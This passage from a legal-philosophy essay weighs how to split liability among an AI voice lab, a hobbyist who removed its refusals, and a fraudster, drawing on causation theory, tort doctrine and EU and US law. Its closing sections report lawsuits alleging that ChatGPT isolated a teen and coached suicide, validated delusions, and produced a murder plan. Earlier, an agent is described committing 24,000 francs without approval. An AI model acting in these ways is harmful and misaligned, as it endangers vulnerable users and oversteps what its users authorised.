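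Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, uses the scalar view to argue that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause.

His example is a crash involving a drunk driver and a rainstorm. Suppose that, against the same background, the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain. Each factor's contribution is its probability divided by the sum of both, so the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. The article originally printed these two results the wrong way round, and a published correction swapped them.

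The same arithmetic can give the lab a very small share. Suppose the probability that this pensioner loses the money is 0.2 given the fraudster's decision to rob them, 0.002 given the hobbyist's altered version and 0.001 given the lab's release. The fraudster then contributed 98.5 per cent, the hobbyist 1 per cent and the lab 0.5 per cent, and the lab would owe about £49. A plan aimed at one person makes that person's loss far more likely than a tool offered to everybody does. A causal measure of this kind can therefore reach almost the same result for the lab as the autonomy doctrine, without any claim that free choices are special.

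Other measures would give different figures, and philosophers have not agreed on which to use. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, accepts that how much someone contributed seems to affect how responsible they are. But she argues that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the relevant differences in contribution. For example, an act either passes the NESS test or fails it, so the test cannot show how much the act contributed.

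### A formal account of moral responsibility

One can also grade responsibility without grading causation, by looking at what each person believed and could have done instead. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) develops an account of this kind for the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. When herders overgraze a shared pasture, for example, no single herder's cattle are necessary or sufficient to ruin it.

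Braham and van Hees argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They model the situation as a game in which everyone picks a strategy and the combination determines the outcome. They use the NESS test to identify causal factors. In the version they published in *Mind*, they formulate the last condition as "avoidance potential".

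In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) translates the account into causal models and corrects it in two places. The games connect each person's strategy directly to the outcome, so they cannot represent a chain such as the one from the lab's release through the hobbyist's version to the telephone call. Beckers therefore uses his own counterfactual version of NESS (CNESS) instead, which can represent such chains.

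His other correction concerns what people should try to avoid. In his translation, Braham and van Hees ask whether the person could have made it less likely that they would *cause* the harm. Beckers imagines an assassin who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a second assassin will flip a switch and set off a bomb. The first assassin can make the explosion certain by flipping his own switch. Because of the wiring, flipping it will count as a cause only if the second assassin does nothing, which has a 40 per cent chance. If he leaves it alone, there is a 60 per cent chance that his omission will count as a cause. So he flips the switch, which makes him less likely to be a cause but makes the explosion more likely. If the second assassin does nothing and the bomb goes off, the first assassin is plainly responsible.

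In Beckers's definition, avoiding the harm comes first and avoiding being its cause comes second. Let A be the person's action, a what they did, a′ something else they could have done, and O = o the outcome. Pr is the probability the person assigned beforehand, and [A ← a] means "if they do a". The person is responsible for O = o if A = a CNESS-causes O = o and, for some alternative a′, one of these holds:

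1. Pr(O = o | [A ← a]) > Pr(O = o | [A ← a′])
2. Pr(O = o | [A ← a]) = Pr(O = o | [A ← a′]), and Pr(A = a CNESS-causes O = o) > Pr(A = a′ CNESS-causes O = o)

For the voice lab, let a be the release, a′ withholding the model and o this pensioner's loss. The release is a CNESS cause of the loss. If the lab believed that releasing the model would make the loss even slightly more likely, it meets condition 1. If it believed that fraudsters would do equally well with a rival's model, it meets condition 2, because only the release could make the lab a cause. If it believed that the release would reduce fraud by drawing people away from a rival model with no refusals, it meets neither condition when one compares the release with withholding the model. But one must also compare the release with one that had stronger refusals, and in that comparison the lab probably meets at least one of the conditions.

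Even a careful lab could easily be responsible in this sense. Beckers intends this, because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame but necessary for it. He therefore adds a degree of responsibility, which compares the action with the best alternative. The degree is the increase in the probability of the harm plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. He leaves the weight α open.

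If the fraudster thinks his call has a 30 per cent chance of success, his degree of responsibility for the pensioner's loss is 0.3 + 0.3α. If the lab thinks its release raises any one pensioner's risk from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, its degree of responsibility is close to zero.

The result is very different if the outcome is described as somebody losing money to a cloned voice, and both parties regard that as certain whatever they do. Neither then increases the probability of the harm. If the lab is also sure that its release will be among the causes, its degree of responsibility is α, while the fraudster's is 0.3α. This makes the lab more than three times as responsible as the fraudster. The narrower description is surely the right one for a claim about one pensioner's £10,000, but the example shows how much such a formula depends on how the outcome is described. The degrees also need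 not add up to 1, so they are not yet shares.

### Two proposals for AI cases

Two legal proposals from 2026 start with the people who built and used the system, and neither relies on a formula. *Acting with AI* draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. An AI agent can imitate this without sharing a plan in the full sense. When an agent causes harm, the court would read the interaction log and look for the step where the agent departed from the plan its user had authorised.

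The proposal sorts cases by that step. If a person controlled the system closely throughout, the system counts as a pure tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, the court asks who controlled or approved those means. If the agent adopted a goal that nobody gave it, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

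In one of the proposal's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised the goal but not the means, so the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent commit money without asking him. His share of responsibility would be larger if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

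The fraudster who types a script into a voice model is using a pure tool, so the proposal does not divide responsibility for his victim's loss. The proposal is more useful when a user tells an agent to raise £10,000 quickly and does not care how. If the log records a chain of steps from that goal to a fraudulent call, the fraud was a means the agent chose, and the lack of a confirmation step would count against the developer. But a confirmation step mainly protects users from their agents. It would not make the victim any safer here, because a user who doesn't care how the money is raised will click "yes".

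*Acting with AI* would hold missing or doctored logs against whoever controlled the logging. This raises a further difficulty when someone runs downloaded weights on his own computer, because the user then controls the logging, and in a case of misuse he is already the most responsible.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) divides responsibility according to what each contributor intended. He describes an AI system's output as the product of human intentions in five layers: the choice of what the system should optimise, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and ongoing oversight. A person's share grows with how specifically they intended the harmful output and how foreseeable that kind of harm was.

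Hilbert compares a developer to someone who makes dice. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result has chosen that result, while the maker of an ordinary die has chosen only the odds, and should answer for whether they were acceptable and whether users were warned. The lab is like the maker of an ordinary die because it chose what its model could do and how readily it would refuse, but the fraudster chose this call, the voice and the victim. Under Hilbert's approach, responsibility can shift towards a user who gets around reasonable safeguards, but the developer remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate.

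The hobbyist is harder to place because Hilbert's table of layers has no separate entry for a fine-tuner, and the hobbyist both retrained the model and removed its safeguards. Hilbert does say that when someone downstream strips the safeguards from a hosted model, the developer's liability should fall and that of deployers or users should rise.

He concedes that it is hard to prove how much each company contributed when one trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it. One of his remedies comes from American pollution cleanup law, which he describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Another is a common fund like the one for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on every dose.

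In this scheme, "intention" covers aims as different as the lab's plan to publish a voice model and the fraudster's plan to steal. Ranking these intentions by how specific they were puts the fraudster first, as almost everybody would. But the ranking doesn't determine whether the lab's share is 1 per cent or 30, so someone still has to choose the number.

### Who bears the fraudster's share?

Suppose a court assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the fraudster, 20 per cent to the hobbyist and 10 per cent to the lab. The fraudster has spent the £10,000 and has no other assets. How much the pensioner recovers depends on the rule about insolvent defendants.

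Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The hobbyist pays £2,000 and the lab £1,000, so the pensioner recovers £3,000 and bears the other £7,000.

Under *joint and several liability*, the pensioner can collect the whole £10,000 from any defendant. A defendant who has paid more than its share can claim *contribution* from the others. If the lab pays, it can recover £2,000 from the hobbyist, but its £7,000 claim against the fraudster is worthless.

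A third rule reallocates the missing share among the defendants who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The hobbyist was twice as much at fault as the lab, so he bears two-thirds of the loss and the lab one-third.

| Rule | Pensioner recovers | Hobbyist bears | Lab bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £3,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Joint and several liability, if the pensioner collects from the lab | £10,000 | £2,000 | £8,000 |
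| Reallocation of the missing share | £10,000 | £6,667 | £3,333 |

Under English law, defendants liable for the same damage are generally jointly and severally liable. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court then divides the cost between them as it finds just and equitable, so it could reach the figures in the bottom row. American states differ widely, and many have limited or abolished joint and several liability.

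The table applies only if somebody can find the hobbyist. If he published under a false name, the pensioner recovers £1,000 under several liability, and under either of the other rules the lab pays the full £10,000. Such cases are likely to be common with open-weight models, where the people downstream are often anonymous or poor. Under those other two rules, a developer could then regularly pay all the damages even if the jury found it only 10 per cent responsible.

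Developers can reasonably call that harsh, but if the lab does not bear the fraudster's £7,000, the pensioner must, and of the two only the lab was careless. *Acting with AI* accepts that its method identifies who is liable but does not fully compensate victims when the liable party cannot pay. It leaves that to strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds.

### Failing to guard against an intentional wrong

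The American *Restatement* has a special rule for cases in which one party intended the harm and another carelessly failed to prevent it. Under section 14 of the third *Restatement*'s volume on apportionment, anyone liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes both their own share and the intentional wrongdoer's.

If a hotel receptionist carelessly gives a thief the key to a guest's room, a jury comparing that carelessness with the deliberate theft will put most of the fault on the thief. Under several liability, the hotel would then owe little because the danger it should have guarded against was so serious. Section 14 prevents this. In *Garcia*, the cab company's 45 per cent share of the $1,605,000 award comes to $722,250, but under section 14 it would owe the entire sum.

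If the rule covered the voice case, the lab would owe £8,000, made up of its own £1,000 share and the fraudster's £7,000. The hobbyist would owe up to £9,000, but the pensioner could not collect more than £10,000 in total. The lab's weak refusals fit the rule's wording quite well, since refusing to impersonate people is meant to protect them and their families from deliberate deception. A court might still hesitate, because the lab has no relationship with the pensioner like the one a hotel has with its guest. This volume also does not directly govern purely financial losses, and not every state follows it.

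### Fault, causation and the size of the pie

Defendants often support several liability by saying that nobody should pay for more of a loss than they caused. But the percentages juries assign may not measure causation. Suppose that in one version of the case the hobbyist removed the refusals because he disliked restrictions on software, and in another because he hoped to help thieves. The causal steps are the same in both, but almost any jury would give him a larger share in the second, so the difference must come from fault.

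Causation may still play a part. English courts consider both how blameworthy each party was and the "causative potency" of what it did. Suppose two companies were equally careless, one supplying the cloned voice and the other a forged photograph, and the pensioner hardly glanced at the photograph. Many people would assign the second company a smaller share. So the percentages probably combine fault and causation, in proportions that nobody states, and a finding that the lab was 10 per cent at fault doesn't show that it caused 10 per cent of the loss.

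Wright distinguishes between who caused a harm, who is legally responsible for it and who finally pays. In 1988 he published a defence of joint and several liability. On his view, each defendant whose wrong was a cause of the whole injury is fully responsible for it, and percentages appear only when one compares the defendants with each other. In the voice case, removing any one party's act would have saved all £10,000.

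Kaiserman's principle supports the opposite conclusion, because it limits each defendant's liability to the degree of its causal contribution. Applying it requires a measure of that contribution, which a jury's finding on fault does not provide. On the probabilities assumed earlier, the lab would owe £49 under his measure but £1,000 if damages were divided by fault.

There is also a moral objection to shares, which suggest that there is a fixed amount of responsibility and that each additional wrongdoer leaves less for the rest. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this idea in 1985. If two snipers shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither is less responsible than if he had fired alone.

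Zimmerman thought the same even when both bullets were needed, because every shot depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest. Critics answer that the other sniper's bullet is a real cause, while the missing vest is only a background condition, so each sniper caused only part of the death. The voice case resembles this disputed version because the loss required all three parties. Even so, the fraudster hardly seems to deserve less blame because a careless lab made his tool, since he would be no guiltier if he had imitated the voice himself without software.

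The same reasoning counts against the autonomy doctrine, since the fraudster can be fully responsible without being the only one.

Compensation, however, is a fixed total that can be divided into shares. The pensioner lost £10,000 and cannot collect that sum three times, so the defendants who can pay need a way to split the cost, and comparing their fault is a sensible one. But if each defendant is responsible for the whole loss, their percentages don't justify leaving the pensioner £7,000 short when some of them can't pay.

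## The view that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm

Many legal economists doubt that a better account of causation would settle who should pay for the fraud. The lab's release, the hobbyist's work, the fraudster's call and the pensioner's trust all belong to a set of conditions that together were sufficient to produce the fraud, so a court that holds one party liable is choosing among several causes. On the economic view, the court should choose the liability rule that will prevent the most harm at the least cost.

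William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1983 that an economic analysis of torts can largely do without causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder position, that causing a harm means raising its probability. That definition suits economists because liability can improve only conduct that affects the chance of harm.

### Coase and Calabresi

This view starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", in which he argued that the problem of harm is reciprocal. When a rancher's cattle stray and eat a farmer's crops, protecting the crops means having less beef, though people usually ask only how to restrain the rancher. Similarly, withholding a voice model protects pensioners but denies it to people who are losing their voices to illness.

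Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient arrangement regardless of who was liable. Suppose the hobbyist's altered model will lead to 100 frauds of £10,000 each, and is worth £20,000 in total to him and its honest users. If the victims could bargain with him and those users beforehand, they would pay £20,000 to stop him publishing it. If he were liable for the frauds, he would keep it to himself without being paid. The model stays unpublished either way, and the liability rule affects only who bears the £20,000 loss.

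The victims cannot bargain, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The liability rule therefore affects how many frauds occur. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed choosing the rule that minimises the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. He would place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party will take a precaution whenever it costs less than paying for the harm, whereas under Learned Hand's formula a court has to make that comparison.

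The table keeps the earlier assumption that stronger refusals would cost the lab £200,000 and prevent fifty frauds.

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Build stronger refusals | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Hobbyist | Keep the altered model to himself | £20,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Fraudsters | Stop stealing | Nothing of value | £1,000,000 |

On these figures, the fraudsters are the cheapest cost avoiders and the lab is the most expensive, although the lab's precaution is still worth taking. So far, the economic view seems to agree with the autonomy doctrine.

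### When the cheapest avoider cannot pay

Liability prevents harm only if people expect to pay. Suppose victims recover their money from one fraudster in twenty. A fraudster can then expect to repay £500 for every £10,000 he steals, which will not stop him. The hobbyist has few assets and published under a false name. If victims can sue only these people, the rule will deter almost nobody.

To deal with this difficulty, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in a 1972 article that liability fall on the party best able to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. In the voice case, that party is probably the lab, which has money, a known address and engineers who can test refusals.

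A reader commenting on the newsletter Hyperdimensional applied similar reasoning to AI. The newsletter had suggested that AI companies be protected from tort claims in exchange for dividing risks with their customers by contract. The commenter replied that the harder cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer, and that the developer can invest in safety far more easily than those people can.

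The pensioner could have taken one easy precaution by hanging up and ringing the grandson. But a liability rule is unlikely to teach people that habit, and a skilled fraudster gives victims no time to think. A bank that delayed unusual payments might prevent more frauds than the lab could, and at lower cost. The theory can place liability on parties, such as the bank, that neither made nor altered the model.

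### Benefits that a developer cannot charge for

If the lab should pay, the law could make it pay for every fraud (strict liability) or only for frauds caused by its carelessness (negligence). Either rule would lead the lab to build the stronger refusals. Under strict liability, they would reduce its costs from £1,000,000 to £700,000. Under negligence, the lab would spend £200,000 on them and owe no damages if they count as reasonable care.

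The choice between negligence and strict liability can determine whether the lab releases the model at all. Suppose the lab gives the weights away and earns £600,000 by advising firms that use them, while honest users gain a further £5 million of value. Under negligence, the lab makes £400,000 and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would also pay £500,000 for the fifty frauds it could not prevent, leaving it with a £100,000 loss. It therefore withholds the model, and the public loses £5 million of benefits to avoid £500,000 of fraud.

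One of Ramakrishnan's central objections to strict liability for misuse, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), is that it makes developers bear all the costs of their models when they receive only part of the benefits. The objection is especially strong for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, because they are useful to so many people in so many ways.

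In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. In another, a tool for sending email efficiently helps a criminal spread malicious software. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely because its model made these wrongs possible. He says much the same of a developer that licenses a model to a university, which then carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. Developers would also find it hard to insure against misuse because the range of possible misuse is so wide.

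An old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also changes how surviving businesses behave. If a developer had to pay whenever a user harmed himself with dosage information, it would probably make its model refuse many people with good reasons to ask. He adds that liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their supply.

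Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, would use subsidies to reward benefits that developers cannot charge for. But a general subsidy wouldn't prevent excessive refusals, because a developer with a large grant would still save money by refusing to write code that might be misused. The state would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could administer that.

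Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This answers much of the objection, since few honest users need such abilities. But it would leave voice cloning and most other misuse to negligence law, and the line is hard to draw. An ability to attack power stations might qualify, but an ability to find flaws in software also helps the people who repair them. American courts have also generally refused to impose this kind of liability on those who sell dangerous things rather than use them.

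The argument about benefits is sound in principle, but its strength depends on amounts that Ramakrishnan does not measure. It is weaker for a hosted model whose users pay nearly as much as it is worth to them. It also does not justify complete immunity. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He would keep negligence liability but have judges dismiss some claims early where liability would suppress valuable uses.

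### When the developer cannot pay either

Some misuse could do more damage than any developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The company can choose among three safety programmes. His figures imply these results, where "total cost" is the cost of the programme plus the expected harm or expected payment.

| Safety programme | Its cost | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
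|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a company under strict liability does best with the basic one, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. A negligence rule can improve on this. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, a company that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face.

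Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On his own figures, that incentive is too weak, because the comprehensive programme would cost the company $200 million and the basic programme only $60 million, even with liability. Neither rule is enough for the worst harms, and he concludes that governments need to regulate frontier AI in advance. Hyperdimensional, which is much warier of tort law, likewise suggests that managers tend to disregard such extreme risks.

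A company that hosts its model may keep logs showing that a criminal used it, but if the company publishes the weights, a victim may never learn which model the criminal used. Requiring victims to prove causation therefore also gives companies a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule offsets this incentive because a court may find the release itself careless. But if nobody can identify the model, the developer pays nothing under either rule.

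Weil's main argument for strict liability is that negligence law examines how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done it at all. That limit would matter greatly to the pensioner if withholding the weights was the only precaution that worked. Ramakrishnan disputes this account of the law, citing Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 House of Lords case that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. A court could apply the same reasoning to releasing a model, though it would then have to weigh the £5 million of benefits against the frauds.

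### The European Union's choice

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and expressly counts software as a product. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If a vandal exploits a defect in a heating system's software and bursts a family's pipes, the manufacturer owes the family full compensation, although it may seek a contribution from the vandal. But the injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award.

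This comes close to rejecting the autonomy doctrine for defective products, but it does not make developers liable for all misuse. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, with some help from presumptions. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A voice model might be defective if its advertised safeguards fail at the first attempt, but imitating voices well does not obviously make it defective.

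The Directive would not cover the lost money even if the pensioner lived in Dublin, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so the hobbyist would probably be exempt, but a company that gives weights away as part of its business would not be.

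The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must turn it into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, people there generally cannot sue a private company directly under the Directive, although courts must interpret existing law to fit it where they can.

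The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said that Europe needed less regulation.

### American laws, bills and proposals

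California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer sued over a fraud can blame the fraudster. The law prevents the liability gap that worried the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers in Britain, but changes little for deliberate misuse.

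The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers who substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it could also be liable. Like the Directive, the bill would focus on the product's safety, and a victim of misuse would still have to connect the loss to a defect.

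Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill of June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems. The protection would apply only if the developers publish enough information about how the systems work. This resembles Calabresi's reasoning, since a doctor who knows a system's limits may be best placed to catch its mistakes. That reasoning does not fit a fraudster, who has no wish to prevent the harm.

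The broadest shield for developers is only a proposal in the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which recommends laws for Congress to pass. One recommendation, quoted by Lawfare, is that states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

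The White House proposal concerns penalties under state law for other people's unlawful conduct. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares it to the statute that protects American gun manufacturers. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* distinguishes it from Section 230, under which websites are not treated as the publishers of what their users post.

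The word "penalize" clearly covers a fine but may not cover an order to compensate a victim. The pensioner could also argue that the claim concerns the lab's own weak refusals rather than the fraudster's conduct, which Tran (2026) calls a grey area in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If Congress adopted a broad version, states could not hold the lab liable even for omitting a cheap and effective precaution. That is hard to defend on Calabresi's reasoning, because it would exempt the one party that liability could influence.

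Congress has several other drafts to consider. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

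Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among the subjects of the bills they are preparing. A broad liability shield therefore looks less likely than it did in March, though President Trump could veto a bill that expanded liability.

### Liability because it is useful

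Supporters of corrective justice, who think tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair losses, object that this approach relies on the wrong reasons for liability. The economists would make the lab pay because it is solvent and easy to find, and because its payment will influence other companies. Those reasons might justify the policy, but they do not show that the lab owes this pensioner anything.

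Economists can reply that a party can be liable without being to blame. Employers pay for their employees' wrongs, and nobody thinks the employers guilty. Somebody also has to bear the £10,000 loss. The commenter on Hyperdimensional stresses that leaving it with the victim is a policy choice too, and that it seems wrong to make the less blameworthy party bear losses. If the rule is public before the lab releases its model, the lab can buy insurance, take precautions or decide not to release it.

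This answers the complaint about blame, but not the one that the theory leaves out the relationship between the two parties. A fine paid to the state would deter the lab just as well as compensation paid to the pensioner. Economists explain compensation as a way of giving victims a reason to sue, so on their account the pensioner is paid for helping to enforce the rule. Most people think the pensioner should get the money because the pensioner lost it.

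The approach can also treat victims as means. If courts denied the pensioner compensation so that other people could keep using a valuable model, the pensioner would bear the loss for their benefit. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may sometimes refuse compensation to avoid suppressing a valuable activity, but he objects to making victims with good claims bear extra legal costs merely so that the public learns more about developers' conduct. That distinction is real, but the pensioner might still object to being refused compensation.

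The objection is much weaker against a mixed view, in which a court first asks whether the lab was careless and whether its carelessness contributed to the loss. The court then uses economic reasoning to help decide what precautions to require and whether the fraudster's choice should excuse the lab. Under this rule, a lab pays partly because its payment is useful, but also because it neglected a precaution that would have protected the victim.

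## Lawsuits that test whether the user's act was free and informed

The man who robbed the pensioner had his plan before he opened the software, so nobody would doubt that he acted freely. In real cases, it is less clear whether the user did. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September 2026 OpenAI was fighting more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death that the claimants link to ChatGPT. Some concern users who harmed themselves, and others concern users who attacked somebody else.

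Nearly everything in these cases is still allegation. When a company asks an American judge to dismiss a claim at the start, the judge assumes the claimant's version of the facts is true and considers only whether it would amount to a legal wrong, so a claimant who gets past that stage has not proved those facts.

The cases differ mainly in where the user's motive came from, what the company knew about the user, and what it could have done. In all of them the company hosted its own model, so it was both developer and deployer.

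### Users whose motive may have come from the system

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google, alleging that the personalised content had contributed to his decision. Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. A federal judge in Florida rejected that argument in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal early. They agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

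In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from the people close to him as his mental health worsened, and became his "suicide coach". They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that he had been at risk before he used it, that it had repeatedly directed him to help, and that he had misused it by breaking the terms of use. Calling this misuse makes his decision look like an intervening act, although he intended no wrong to anyone and the alleged misuse was only a breach of the company's rules.

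Whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation depends on which version of the autonomy doctrine a court applies. The Lords in *Kennedy* made exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and both boys arguably fit both exceptions. For an adult of sound mind, *Kennedy* suggests that suicide would break the chain, since Bosque's informed choice cleared the man who gave him the heroin even though Bosque harmed only himself. Under Moore's conditions, even an adult's suicide would not break the chain, because the later person must be highly culpable, and someone who takes his own life in despair hardly is.

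American courts have traditionally been closer to *Kennedy* on this point. They have tended to treat suicide as a superseding cause unless the defendant's wrong took away the person's control over his actions or the defendant had custody of him, as a hospital or jail does. Claimants therefore have a strong reason to allege manipulation and not merely a failure to warn.

The director of Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents several claimants, said that OpenAI's models are designed to manipulate users' emotions and exploit their vulnerabilities to keep them talking (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The closest English precedent is *Field*, in which months of drugging and false affection led a man to drink himself to death. Field wanted his victim dead, though, and nobody alleges that a chatbot company wants its users to die. That difference greatly affects how much blame the company deserves,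 but it matters less to whether the victim chose freely, which depends on what happened to him rather than on anyone's motive.

OpenAI's point that Adam Raine was already at risk concerns factual causation. If he would have died anyway, ChatGPT's messages fail the but-for test. They could still pass the NESS test if they were among the reasons he acted on, but a log of what appeared on his screen doesn't show how much the messages influenced him.

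One of three suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026 looks stronger on this point. It concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental illness and whose death the police could not trace to any family or emotional cause. The other two claimants say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join similar cases that a San Francisco court is handling together.

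In a November 2026 suit, the intended victim was someone other than the user. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing if they divorced, then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment. It also alleges that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of safety. The allegations are very recent and have not been tested in court.

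If the allegations are true, the order of events matters. A woman who already wanted her husband dead when she asked the system for help had her own motive. But if she was unhappy when she started and the conversations persuaded her that he was a threat, part of her motive came from the system. That would put in doubt Moore's third condition, that the later person acts independently of any motive the defendant supplied.

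Her own guilt is a separate matter, because even if her husband really had planned to leave her penniless, that would not excuse killing him. She could be a responsible adult who intended a murder, meeting Moore's fourth and seventh conditions, and still not meet the third. She would then be fully to blame, but the chain of causation back to OpenAI would be unbroken.

The delusion went further in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT allegedly told him that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. A man who believes that may think he is defending himself, so his act looks less free and much less informed than the North Carolina woman's. Courthouse News reports the allegation that the deaths would not have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked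 murder-suicide* adds that the family blames a design that flatters and validates users.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the family's suit because the executor of the mother's estate was already suing in a California state court. The judge refused. The ruling settled which courts may hear the claims but did not decide whether ChatGPT caused any harm.

### An attacker the company says it knew nothing about

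A gunman killed two people and wounded several more at Florida State University in April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, is charged with the murders and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say ChatGPT gave him advice useful in planning the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her claim that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone when the police might need to investigate. Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI in August.

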